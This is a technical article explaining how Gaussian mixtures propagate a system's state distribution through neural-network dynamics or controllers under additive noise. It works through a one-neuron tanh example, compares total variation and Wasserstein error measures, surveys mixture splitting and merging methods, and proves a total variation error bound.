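# Gaussian mixture propagation with formal error bounds through neural network dynamics

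## The prediction problem and the tools it needs

Gaussian mixture propagation forecasts the behavior of a system subject to continual random noise. At each time step, it approximates the probability distribution of the system's state with a weighted sum of Gaussian (normal) distributions, then carries that sum forward to the next step. Some versions also compute an error bound, an upper limit on the distance between the approximation and the true distribution. Engineers now use neural networks to steer machines, and also to replace the equations of a machine's motion when those equations are missing or too slow to solve. In both cases, the network transforms probability distributions into ones that no simple formula describes, so the forecaster has to approximate them.

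### The system

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the system at step t. For a pendulum it would hold the angle and the angular velocity. The model is

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t),

where f is a fixed function and w(t) is noise, drawn afresh at each step and independent of everything before it. Unless the text says otherwise, w(t) is Gaussian with mean zero and a known covariance Σ (in one dimension, the square of the standard deviation). The starting state x(0) may be a known point or may itself be random.

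In some applications, f is a neural network. An engineer records how a system moves, trains a network to predict the next state from the present one, and then runs the network on its own output. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, include such systems as a case of this model, and they test their method on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that models a pendulum. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, also iterate a network as a one-step map, but they allow its weights to be random as well.

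In other applications, the physics is known and the neural network is the controller. If h(x, u) describes the plant (the machine under control) with control input u, and the controller sets u = k(x), then substitution gives a single function again, f(x) = h(x, k(x)). *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) makes this substitution for a general differentiable control policy, so everything that follows applies to both learned models and learned controllers.

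The substitution requires a controller that receives the true state. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), the network acts on noisy measurements instead. Measurement noise passes through the network before it reaches the plant, so the system no longer has the form "function plus noise".

Much of the work on verifying neural networks in control loops does not use probabilities. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for instance, takes dynamics in the form of a known equation or a learned neural model and encloses every state that the closed loop can reach under bounded uncertainty. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every state is possible after one step and the enclosure would have to be the whole space. An informative prediction must instead give the probability that the state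 lies in each region.

### One neuron, two steps

A small example will serve throughout:

x(t+1) = 0.8 tanh(x(t)) + w(t), with w(t) normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1.

The function f(x) = 0.8 tanh(x) is a network with a single neuron. The graph of tanh is an S-shaped curve that is close to the line y = x around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. So f(x) always lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and its steepest slope is 0.8, at x = 0.

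Suppose the system starts at the known point x(0) = 1. Then f(1) = 0.609, and the noise is the only random part of x(1), so x(1) is normal with mean 0.609 and standard deviation 0.1. More generally, in any dimension, given x(t) = x, the next state has the distribution N(f(x), Σ), a Gaussian with mean f(x) and covariance Σ. This conditional distribution is called the transition kernel. It is Gaussian however complicated the network is, because the network affects only its mean.

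The distribution stops being Gaussian at the second step, because the input to f is now Gaussian and f is nonlinear. A value one standard deviation below the mean of x(1) lands 0.059 below f(0.609) = 0.435, while a value one standard deviation above lands only 0.053 above, since tanh is already flattening there. Adding w(1) smooths the resulting asymmetry but doesn't remove it, and x(2) has mean 0.432, standard deviation 0.115 and a slight left skew.

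That departure is very mild, and replacing x(2) by a single Gaussian would lose almost nothing. The departure is larger when the same system starts from a standard normal distribution instead of a point. The flat ends of tanh then squeeze the outer parts of the distribution into narrow bands near −0.8 and 0.8, so the density after f has two peaks at about ±0.77. The noise smooths them, but x(1) still has two peaks, near ±0.63, each about 1.4 times as high as the dip at zero, where a single Gaussian with the right mean would have its peak.

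If f is linear, with f(x) = Ax + b, a Gaussian state with mean m and covariance S becomes another Gaussian with mean Am + b and covariance ASAᵀ + Σ, and the state remains Gaussian at every later step. A neural network with curved activations generally does not keep the state Gaussian.

### The exact recursion

There is an exact rule for moving a distribution forward. Write pₜ for the probability density of x(t) and p(y | x) for the density of the transition kernel. Then

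pₜ₊₁(y) = ∫ p(y | x) pₜ(x) dx.

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. It gives how likely the system is to be at y next by averaging the likelihood of a jump from x to y over the distribution of current states x. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) starts from this equation and points out that the kernel usually has a closed form, but the integral generally has none once f is nonlinear, which is a problem because the next step needs the integral's result as its input.

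With additive noise, the rule also splits into two steps, which is how Adams and colleagues write it. The first step sends the distribution of x(t) through f. The result, called the pushforward, is the distribution of f(x(t)). The probability it gives to a set A is the original probability of all the points that f sends into A. The second step convolves the pushforward with the noise distribution, which gives the distribution of f(x(t)) plus independent noise. Only the pushforward causes difficulty. Convolution with a Gaussian smooths the distribution, and for some inputs the result has an exact formula.

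### From weighted points to a mixture

A mixture is a weighted sum of distributions, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Sampling from it means picking a component at random according to the weights, then drawing from that component. In a Gaussian mixture, every component is Gaussian. Gaussian mixtures can have several peaks, be skewed or have uneven tails, yet their means and covariances are easy to compute.

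The Chapman–Kolmogorov equation already describes a mixture. With Gaussian noise, p(y | x) is a Gaussian centred at f(x), so the true distribution of the next state is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each point x, weighted by how likely x is. The only problem is that this mixture has infinitely many components, so the method needs a way to reduce them to a finite number.

Quantization replaces a continuous distribution P with a finite list of weighted points. It divides the state space into N cells R₁, …, R_N, picks one point for each cell, called its location, and moves all the probability in the cell to that point. The result is N locations c₁, …, c_N with weights π₁ = P(R₁), …, π_N = P(R_N). A common choice of cells is the Voronoi partition, in which every point belongs to the cell whose location is nearest.

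A list of weighted points is something a network can handle. It takes N evaluations:

1. The function f carries the location cᵢ to f(cᵢ). The weight πᵢ travels with it unchanged, so the pushforward of the quantized distribution is again a list of weighted points.
2. The noise blurs each point separately. A point at f(cᵢ) plus Gaussian noise has the distribution N(f(cᵢ), Σ).
3. Adding up gives π₁ N(f(c₁), Σ) + … + π_N N(f(c_N), Σ), a Gaussian mixture with N components.

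In the running example, x(1) is normal with mean 0.609 and standard deviation 0.1. We use three locations, 0.487, 0.609 and 0.732, whose nearest-point cells hold probabilities 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The neuron maps these locations to 0.361, 0.435 and 0.499. The approximation to x(2) is therefore a mixture of three Gaussians centred at those values, each with standard deviation 0.1 and weighted by its cell's probability. The mixture's mean is 0.432, which matches the true mean to three decimals. Its components are slightly closer together on the right than on the left, so even this crude approximation is skewed to the left, as the true distribution is.

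All the components share the covariance of the noise. The network determines where they are centered but not how wide they are, so a system with very little noise produces a mixture of narrow peaks. When the noise is itself a mixture of several Gaussians, as in the work of Prattis and colleagues, each location produces one component for each Gaussian in the noise. When the noise does not simply add to f(x), Figueiredo and colleagues still build a mixture in their 2024 paper, but its components take the form of the transition kernel, and replacing them with Gaussians adds another error term.

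At the next time step, the method quantizes the mixture it has just built and repeats the process. From then on, it works from its own approximation rather than the true distribution, so the errors from all earlier steps pass through f along with the weights. Tracking these errors first requires choosing how to measure them.

### Two ways to measure the error

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

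TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

It lies between 0 and 1. When both distributions have densities, it equals half the area between the two curves. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a standard review, also give it in terms of couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a way of drawing a pair (X, Y) jointly so that X follows P and Y follows Q. Total variation is the smallest probability of X ≠ Y that any coupling can achieve. (Some authors use twice this value, so numbers from different papers may need rescaling.)

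The Wasserstein distance looks at couplings too, but asks how far apart X and Y are. For order ρ,

W_ρ(P, Q) = (inf E‖X − Y‖^ρ)^(1/ρ), over all couplings of P and Q.

The usual picture is of moving a heap of earth, P, into a desired shape, Q. A coupling is a plan that specifies which earth goes where, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the earth moves under the best plan (for order 2, the root mean square distance). *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces distances of this kind to a 1957 paper in which Maurice Fréchet developed a proposal by Paul Lévy. The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the state, such as metres or radians, and has no upper bound on an unbounded space.

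Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can give very different values for the same pair of distributions. For example, a point mass at 0 and a point mass at 0.01 have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, because the event "the state is exactly 0" has probability one under the first distribution and zero under the second. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.01, because all the mass has to move exactly that far.

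If we blur both points with the same Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the Wasserstein distance stays at 0.01. Sliding one Gaussian onto the other moves all its mass by 0.01, and no plan can move it less, because the means still differ by that much. Total variation, however, changes a great deal. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it equals erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function, a rescaled normal probability. Figueiredo and colleagues use the general form of this formula for their total variation bounds.

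| Standard deviation of the noise | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| none (two points) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 (the running example) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Total variation is usable here only because of the noise. A quantized distribution always has total variation distance 1 from the continuous distribution it came from, since it puts all its weight on a handful of points to which the original gives probability zero. After a step of noise, both distributions have smooth densities, and the distance between them can be small. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) records the general fact that once two distributions have been blurred by a smooth enough one, their Wasserstein distance of order 1 bounds their total variation distance. For noise of standard deviation 0.1 in one dimension, the formula above shows that total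 variation after the noise is at most about four times the Wasserstein distance before it. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the factor would be about 400, and the bound would rarely be informative.

Neither total variation nor Wasserstein distance is always stricter, though the table might suggest that total variation is. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, give an example for each direction. In the first, a distribution puts probability 1 − 1/n on the point 0 and 1/n on the point n. As n grows, its total variation distance to a point mass at 0 goes to 0, but its Wasserstein distance of order 1 stays at 1 because the mass 1/n has to move a distance n. In the second, a density on the interval from 0 to 1 oscillates around the value 1 with increasing frequency. It approaches the uniform distribution in Wasserstein distance because mass only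 has to move to the next trough, but its total variation distance from uniform never falls below about 0.32.

If the total variation distance is at most 0.04, the probability of any event, including a crash, is within 0.04 of its probability under the mixture. A Wasserstein bound alone does not limit the error in event probabilities this way. It guarantees that the true mean differs from the mixture's mean by at most the bound, and it controls higher moments up to its order.

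### What makes a bound formal

In this literature, a formal bound is a number that an algorithm computes for one particular system, mixture and time step, with a proof that the true error is no larger. Such a bound can be calculated by hand for the three-component mixture for x(2). Moving each part of x(1) to its nearest location gives a root mean square distance of 0.044. The neuron multiplies distances by at most 0.8, and adding the same noise to both distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The true distribution of x(2) therefore lies within Wasserstein distance 0.035 of the mixture. The actual distance, which can also be calculated in one dimension, is about 0.003. The bound is correct but more than ten times too large, which is possible because the proof does not limit how far the bound can exceed the true error.

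The argument relied on the factor 0.8, which must hold for every possible input. School calculus gives this factor for one neuron, but a real network requires a separate computation, such as linear bound propagation, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions.

Simulation gives a different kind of guarantee. If a system runs 10,000 times without entering a forbidden region, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of entering is below about 3 in 10,000. This bound is often tighter than anything in this field, and it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But it covers only the event counted, it holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty, and very rare failures require very many runs. Prattis and colleagues raise the same sampling problem with scenario methods, which design a controller against a set of sampled disturbances. They say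 the guarantees hold for any noise distribution but require many samples when safety is critical.

A proof of convergence shows that the error tends to zero as the number of components grows, but it need not show how large the error is with, say, 100 components. In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) state two separate requirements, an approximation that can be made as accurate as desired and a computable upper limit on the error of a given approximation. Only the second is a formal bound in the sense used here.

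Some recent work also offers error bounds, but with a weaker guarantee. *Physics-informed Learning for Orbital Uncertainty Propagation with Error Bounds* (2026) trains one network to approximate the density of an orbiting object's state and another to approximate the first network's error. If the second network is accurate enough, the error bound holds and bounds on event probabilities follow rigorously. That accuracy is supported experimentally, by comparisons with high-fidelity reference solutions, so the guarantee as a whole is only as reliable as those comparisons.

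Even an unconditional bound applies only to the model of the system. In the pendulum example of Adams and colleagues, f is a network trained to imitate the pendulum, and the bound covers that network's behaviour under the stated noise. If the network approximates the pendulum poorly, the forecast can be wrong even though every bound holds. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* makes the same distinction between a nominal model, which can be analysed, and the actual system. The gap is narrower when the network is only the controller, because the analysed network is the one that will run and the doubt is about the equations of the plant. Adams and colleagues take f as given, but they close part of the gap by allowing for uncertainty in the distributions of the noise and the starting state. Each distribution need only lie in an ambiguity ball, the set of all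 distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a known one, and the bound holds for every distribution in the ball.

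## Gaussian mixtures without a computed error bound

Most people who forecast with Gaussian mixtures never compute an error bound. They build a mixture, compare it with a large simulation on a few test problems, and use it if the two agree. In the running example, the bound was more than ten times the true error, so someone who can simulate the system may reasonably prefer to spend the computing time on a better mixture.

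The practice comes from filtering, the task of estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. Alspach and Sorenson (1972), in *Nonlinear Bayesian estimation using Gaussian sum approximations*, noted that a weighted sum of Gaussian densities can approximate another density arbitrarily closely. If each Gaussian is narrow enough, f is nearly linear across it, and the formulas for linear systems apply to each one separately. Each measurement then shifts weight towards the components that predicted it well. Gaussian sum filters are still in use, and Tsampourakis and Elvira (2026), in *A Gaussian Sum Filter for Unifying Gaussian and Particle Filters*, count them as one of two prominent families of approximate methods. A pure forecast lacks the measurements that keep correcting a filter's errors.

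Each component of a Gaussian sum has its own covariance, which changes as the component is propagated through f, whereas the components produced by quantization all have the covariance of the noise. If f is linear and the initial distribution is Gaussian, a Gaussian sum therefore needs only one component, while quantization would need many, especially when the noise is small.

### Carrying one component through the function

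The simplest method is linearization, which replaces f by its tangent at the component's mean and applies the linear formulas. This has some theoretical support for networks built from ReLU units, which return a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* that local linearization is an optimal approximation in total variation for the ReLU function.

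The unscented transform evaluates f at a few points around the mean, then takes the weighted mean and covariance of the results, so it needs no derivatives. In one dimension, a common choice is the mean m with weight 2/3 and the two points m ± √3 s with weight 1/6 each, where s is the standard deviation. *Scaled unscented transform Gaussian sum filter*, by Luo, Moroz and Hoteit, combines the transform with a mixture, and *Nonlinear uncertainty propagation for perturbed two-body orbits* applies it to each Gaussian in a mixture that describes an orbiting object.

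Moment matching aims to compute the exact mean and covariance of f(x). *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* derives the covariance of random variables after common activation functions, and Thompson (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, gives exact expressions for the mean and variance of a network's output under Gaussian input. However, the mean and covariance do not determine the shape of the distribution, and once a Gaussian with the same moments replaces the true distribution, the moments at the next step are no longer exact.

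In the running example, the initial state is standard normal, and x(1) has standard deviation 0.512 and two peaks. Linearization gives a single Gaussian whose standard deviation is too large, 0.806, because it extends the steep slope at zero out to where tanh is flat. The unscented transform gives 0.445. Moment matching gives the correct standard deviation, but still only one peak.

### Splitting a component

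The remedy is to replace a wide Gaussian by several narrower ones before it passes through f. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *An adaptive split–combine Gaussian mixture filter for nonlinear and multimodal state estimation*, use three. If the parent has mean m, standard deviation s and weight W, then

- the central child has mean m and weight 0.562W,
- the two outer children have means m ± 1.033s and weight 0.219W each,
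- all three have standard deviation 0.707s, which halves the variance.

These values minimize the largest gap between the parent's density and the sum of its children.

The split turns the standard normal initial distribution into three components with means −1.033, 0 and 1.033. The mixture fits the original closely, with a density at zero of 0.402 instead of 0.399 and a variance of 0.968 instead of 1. To keep the variance at exactly 1, each component would need a variance of 1 − 2 × 0.219 × 1.033² = 0.532 instead of 0.5.

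The next step is to linearize f at each of the three means. At the central mean, f has its full slope of 0.8, and after the noise is added, the central component has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.574. The outer two components move to ±0.620, and because the slope there is only 0.32, their standard deviation shrinks to 0.247. The sum of the three components has two peaks, each 1.4 times as high as the dip between them. This ratio matches the true one, but the peaks are at about ±0.55 instead of ±0.63.

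| Approximation to x(1) | Standard deviation | Peaks | Probability that x(1) lies outside −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.512 | 2 | 0.0014 |
| One component, linearized | 0.806 | 1 | 0.21 |
| One component, unscented | 0.445 | 1 | 0.025 |
| One component, exact moments | 0.512 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Three components, linearized | 0.617 | 2 | 0.073 |
| Three components, unscented | 0.504 | 1 | 0.037 |

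With the unscented transform, the same three components form a single peak, although their standard deviation is nearly right. The split even worsens the unscented estimate of the tail, from 0.025 to 0.037. Further splits would improve all of these results, but a user who had the approximations without the first row could not tell which one to trust.

Other splits trade the width of the children against their number. *A flexible and robust approach to univariate Gaussian splitting* (Mikhin and Xiourouppa, 2026) surveys them. The simplest makes two equal children at m ± 0.5s, each with a standard deviation of 0.866s, hardly narrower than the parent. One widely used optimization reduces the standard deviation to 0.672s with three children and 0.442s with five. Mikhin and Xiourouppa fix the number and width of the children first, since these determine how much computation the split requires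 and how much it helps, and then solve for spacing and weights. With children one fifth as wide as the parent, every ten extra children reduce the error of their split by a factor of between 10 and 100.

In several dimensions a split also needs a direction, a unit vector v. Kulik and LeGrand (2024), in *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting*, place the children at m + μᵢv with weights wᵢ, where the offsets μᵢ average to zero. If all children share one covariance, it must be

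S_child = S − (Σ wᵢμᵢ²) vvᵀ

for the mixture to keep the parent's mean and covariance S exactly. The formula takes from the parent's covariance whatever the spread of the children's means puts back. Spreading them too far would leave a negative variance, and Kulik and LeGrand prove that the children are valid exactly when Σ wᵢμᵢ² is at most 1/(vᵀS⁻¹v). That limit is the variance that remains along v once all the other directions are known. Kim and colleagues shift the outer children along Sv instead. This halves the variance along any chosen v, at the price of the small loss of total variance seen above.

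### Where to split, and when

Early methods split along the direction of greatest variance, regardless of f. If a network's output barely depends on one of its inputs, splitting along that input achieves little, however uncertain the input is. *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) still lists the greatest-variance rule among its candidates, alongside newer ones that take f into account.

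Kulik and LeGrand compare several of the newer rules. One picks the direction that the linearized function stretches most, another the direction with the largest second derivative, and a third the direction in which the matrix of first derivatives changes most. A fourth compares the slope at the mean with the slope that best fits the points of the unscented transform. Each rule also has a version that searches over points of equal probability instead of equal distance, so that a strongly curved direction with almost no uncertainty isn't chosen for splitting. *Higher-Order Tensor-Based Deferral of Gaussian Splitting for Orbit Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) builds on this idea of weighing nonlinearity against uncertainty.

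None of the rules works everywhere. Kulik and LeGrand report that linear stretching performs well for long orbit forecasts but poorly for atmospheric entry and landing. In orbital motion, the direction of greatest stretching nearly coincides with the direction of greatest curvature, which probably explains why the rule performs well there.

The same measures can decide whether to split at all. Kim and colleagues use a check that needs no derivatives. They apply it to the equation of motion in continuous time. Carried over to a one-dimensional map f, it reads

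ε = |½(f(m + 2s) − f(m)) − (f(m + s) − f(m))| / |f(m)|.

For a straight line, half the change over two standard deviations equals the change over one, so ε is zero. Kim and colleagues split a component when its ε exceeds 0.05. In the running example, a component with mean 0.609 and standard deviation 0.1 has ε = 0.007 and is correctly not split, because its image is almost Gaussian. The outer components produced by splitting the standard normal have ε = 0.08 and would be split again.

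Measures based on second derivatives miss the nonlinearity in this example. The second derivative of tanh at zero is zero, so these measures are zero for the standard normal start, even though f turns that distribution into one with two peaks. Comparing slopes detects the nonlinearity, because the slope at the mean is 0.8 and the line that best fits the unscented points has slope 0.43.

### Weights and merging

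Most methods keep a component's weight fixed as the component moves. This is reasonable for narrow components, but when wide ones deform, different weights may fit the true density better. *Uncertainty Propagation for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Using Gaussian Mixture Models* (Terejanu, Singla and colleagues, 2008) recomputes the weights using the Fokker–Planck–Kolmogorov equation, which governs how a density evolves in continuous time, as the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation does from step to step. A mixture whose components have moved by linear theory only approximately satisfies this equation, so the method chooses the weights that minimize the mismatch. This is a quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently. *A gaussian function network for uncertainty propagation through nonlinear dynamical system* (Singla and Singh, 2008) does the same, and *Adaptive Gaussian Sum Filter for Nonlinear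 Bayesian Estimation* extends the idea to filtering.

The mismatch carries information about the error, but these methods use it to improve the mixture. A small mismatch in the equation does not by itself bound the distance to the true distribution. Kim and colleagues also raise the practical objections that the number of components stays fixed and that the optimization has to run again at every small time step.

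Repeated splitting has the opposite problem, since the number of components multiplies. Kim and colleagues therefore merge pairs. The merged component takes over the pair's combined weight, mean and covariance. To decide which pairs to merge, they use

B = ½[(w₁ + w₂) log det S₁₂ − w₁ log det S₁ − w₂ log det S₂],

where S₁₂ is the merged covariance. B is a proven upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions) between the mixtures before and after the merge. So a formal bound does exist here, for one operation. It isn't a strict one. The default threshold is 0.05, and by Pinsker's inequality, which converts this divergence into total variation, a single merge could change the probability of an event by up to 0.16. Kim and colleagues don't add these amounts up, and B says nothing about the error from splitting or from linearizing f.

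The whole scheme does well in tests on a Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system that alternates between slow drift and fast jumps. Kim and colleagues compared its forecasts with 50,000 simulated trajectories. As they made the system more nonlinear, the area between the forecast and simulated density curves stayed nearly constant for their method and rose for the others, including an older splitting scheme that used more components. This result is the best argument for doing without a bound, but the tests cover only one family of systems, up to time 30, and the reference is itself a simulation.

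### Mixtures through trained networks

In *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023) apply splitting and merging to trained neural networks whose inputs come from imperfect sensors, such as cameras. They represent the uncertain input as a Gaussian mixture and propagate it through the network without assuming that the output or any intermediate layer is Gaussian. A criterion based on the Wasserstein distance controls the splitting.

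Monchot and colleagues derive a guarantee that the estimated output distribution converges, which supports the choice of splitting rule but does not bound the error of the particular mixture at which the algorithm stops. The method is therefore not certified, although its splitting criterion can make it seem so. A splitting criterion only has to find the components that most need refinement, and it can do that well even if its values are too small. A bound must never be too small and must include every source of error up to the output. Methods that refine a mixture according to a certified bound must meet both requirements.

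Monchot and colleagues obtained highly accurate output densities across a wide range of datasets and networks, using a reasonable amount of computation compared with plain simulation. But they studied a single pass from input to output, and an error that is harmless after one pass can grow over a hundred passes.

### What a finite mixture can miss

Splitting a Gaussian loses accuracy first in the tails. Under a standard normal, the probability of a value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean is 0.0027. The three-way split reduces this to 0.0012, and beyond 4 standard deviations it leaves only about a tenth of the true probability. This error arises before the mixture passes through the network. Mikhin and Xiourouppa find the same problem with their more accurate splits, which give no approximation at all beyond the outermost component. They accept it because the core of the distribution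 matters more than its tails in tracking problems. The tails matter more when estimating the probability of a crash.

Pruning removes more. Kim and colleagues delete components with weight below 0.0001. An outer child reaches that level after seven consecutive outward splits if nothing merges in between. Terejanu, Singla and colleagues (2011) address part of the problem in *Decision Based Uncertainty Propagation Using Adaptive Gaussian Mixtures* by using the decision maker's knowledge in the approximation. That helps when someone knows in advance which region matters.

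A mixture can also lose a whole peak. Suppose a network controller steers left of an obstacle for most states but right when the state is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of some component. The unscented transform evaluates the network at up to 1.73 standard deviations, and the check of Kim and colleagues goes up to 2. If the network is nearly linear below the switch, ε is small, the component stays whole, and the method sends all of its probability left, although 0.6 per cent should go right. The forecast then has no second peak, and none of the quantities the method computes is unusual. In a simulation of 50,000 runs from that component, about 310 would go right, which would expose the mistake, but if the switch were at 4.5 standard deviations, most likely none would.

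## Bounding the error in total variation

To guarantee that it catches a lost peak, a method has to examine the network over whole regions of the state space rather than at a few points. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) divide the space into cells, compute the largest error that could come from treating all the states in a cell as one state, and weight that error by the cell's probability. Suppose a controller's switch lies in a cell that stretches from 2 to 3 standard deviations above the mean. The cell has a probability of 0.021, so the error bound rises by up to that amount, even if no one suspected a switch there.

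### Why total variation

Figueiredo and colleagues chose total variation because a single bound limits the error in the probability of every event. An engineer can therefore compute the mixture first, then choose the events, change them, or check several at once. The bound also applies to expected values. If it is 0.05, the expected value of any function of the state with values between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.05.

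Total variation also does not depend on units. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) uses couplings to show that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the total variation between them, and that an invertible function leaves it unchanged. A pendulum forecast therefore has the same error in degrees as in radians. Wasserstein distance requires choosing how many radians of angle count as much as one radian per second of angular velocity.

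Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, had earlier bounded the largest difference between the true and approximate densities at any point, instead of the total variation. Their method restricts the state space to a bounded region, partitions it into finitely many cells, and replaces the system with a Markov chain that jumps between the cells with fixed probabilities. Bounding the error in an event's probability then requires multiplying the density bound by the event's length, area or volume, so large events get poor bounds.

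Soudjani and Abate also need a finite value for

M = sup ∫ p(y | x) dx, over all next states y,

where the integral runs over the present state x. For the single neuron, M is infinite. Every large x leads to nearly the same f(x), close to 0.8, so for y = 0.8 the integrand does not shrink as x grows. Any network whose output levels off has this problem unless the user bounds the state space from the start. The total variation bound has no such requirement.

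### The theorem and its proof

The mixture is the one that quantization produces. Write Qₜ for the approximation at step t and qₜ for its density, with Q₀ equal to the true starting distribution P₀. Partition the space into cells R₁, …, R_N, choose a location cᵢ in each, and let πᵢ = Qₜ(Rᵢ) be the probability that the current mixture gives to the cell. The next mixture is

qₜ₊₁(y) = π₁ p(y | c₁) + … + π_N p(y | c_N).

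Figueiredo and colleagues use boxes as cells and the centre of each box as its location.

The new error depends on how much the transition kernel varies within a cell. Let

s(x, c) = ½ ∫ |p(y | x) − p(y | c)| dy

be the total variation distance between the kernel at x and the kernel at c. It is 0 if the next state has the same distribution from both points, and 1 if the next state always reveals which point the system came from. The theorem states that

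TV(Pₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁) ≤ TV(Pₜ, Qₜ) + Σᵢ πᵢ max s(x, cᵢ),

where each maximum is over all x in the cell Rᵢ.

The proof compares both distributions with a third. Let Mₜ₊₁ be the distribution that results from sending the mixture Qₜ through the true system with no approximation at all. Its density is

mₜ₊₁(y) = ∫ p(y | x) qₜ(x) dx.

Nobody can compute this integral in general, but the proof only needs it to exist. By the triangle inequality,

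TV(Pₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁) ≤ TV(Pₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) + TV(Mₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁).

Pₜ₊₁ and Mₜ₊₁ come from the same exact dynamics and differ only in the distribution of the state one step earlier. So

TV(Pₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) = ½ ∫ | ∫ p(y | x) (pₜ(x) − qₜ(x)) dx | dy

≤ ½ ∫∫ p(y | x) |pₜ(x) − qₜ(x)| dx dy

= ½ ∫ |pₜ(x) − qₜ(x)| dx = TV(Pₜ, Qₜ).

The inequality comes from moving the absolute value inside the integral. The last line integrates over y first and uses ∫ p(y | x) dy = 1. A coupling argument gives the same result without calculus. We can start two copies of the system so that they agree with probability 1 − TV(Pₜ, Qₜ), and feed both the same noise. If the copies agree at the start, they continue to agree, so the probability that they differ does not increase.

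Mₜ₊₁ and Qₜ₊₁ share the earlier distribution, Qₜ, and differ because the mixture moves every state to its location first. Since πᵢ is the integral of qₜ over Rᵢ, subtracting the two densities gives

mₜ₊₁(y) − qₜ₊₁(y) = Σᵢ ∫_{Rᵢ} (p(y | x) − p(y | cᵢ)) qₜ(x) dx.

Taking absolute values inside the sum and the integral, then integrating over y and halving, gives

TV(Mₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁) ≤ Σᵢ ∫_{Rᵢ} s(x, cᵢ) qₜ(x) dx ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ max s(x, cᵢ).

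Adding the bounds on TV(Pₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) and TV(Mₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁) proves the theorem.

The error term added at each step depends only on the known mixture Qₜ, so an algorithm can compute it. The error from the previous step carries over with a factor of 1, however steep f is, so errors add up but an unstable system doesn't multiply them.

### The Gaussian form

With Gaussian noise, s has an exact formula. The kernels at x and c are N(f(x), Σ) and N(f(c), Σ), which have the same covariance. Multiplying the state by Σ^(−1/2) is an invertible operation, so it leaves total variation unchanged. It turns both kernels into round Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, whose means lie a distance

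D = √((f(x) − f(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(c)))

apart. D is the distance between f(x) and f(c) in units of the noise's standard deviation.

Only the coordinate along the line between the means still matters. The two bell curves cross halfway, so the event that separates them best is "closer to the mean at f(x) than to the mean at f(c)". Its probability is Φ(D/2) under one kernel and 1 − Φ(D/2) under the other, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The difference is

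s(x, c) = 2Φ(D/2) − 1 = erf(h), with h = D / (2√2).

Devroye and colleagues state the same formula as an equality, so this step does not loosen the bound. Because erf is increasing, the largest s in a cell is erf of the largest h. The bound depends on the network only through this one number per cell.

For other noise, the kernel distance needs its own calculation. With uniform noise, Figueiredo and colleagues compute it from the overlap of two boxes. When the covariance of the noise changes with the state, they suggest going through the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality, which Devroye and colleagues write out for Gaussians:

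TV ≤ ½ √(tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂ − I) + (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) − log det(Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹)).

This indirect bound is moderately loose. If the covariances are equal, it reduces to D/2, which for small D is about a quarter larger than the exact value of roughly 0.4D.

### States outside the partition

A Gaussian mixture spreads over the whole space, so a finite number of bounded cells cannot cover it. Figueiredo and colleagues enclose the mixture in a box that holds at least 1 − ε of its probability, and everything outside the box counts as one more cell. Since s is never larger than 1, that cell adds at most ε to the bound, whatever the network does out there. They choose ε far below δ/T, where δ is the error the user will accept over T steps. Then they cut up the cells inside the box until the bound at each step is within its share of δ. (Their pseudocode allows a bound of tδ/T after step t + 1, which comes to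 zero for the first step, so the factor t should evidently be t + 1.)

In the running example, the neuron's output always lies between −0.8 and 0.8. After any step, the state lies between −1.3 and 1.3 with a probability of more than 0.999999, because these bounds are five standard deviations of noise beyond the output's range. The same partition of that interval can therefore be used for every later step.

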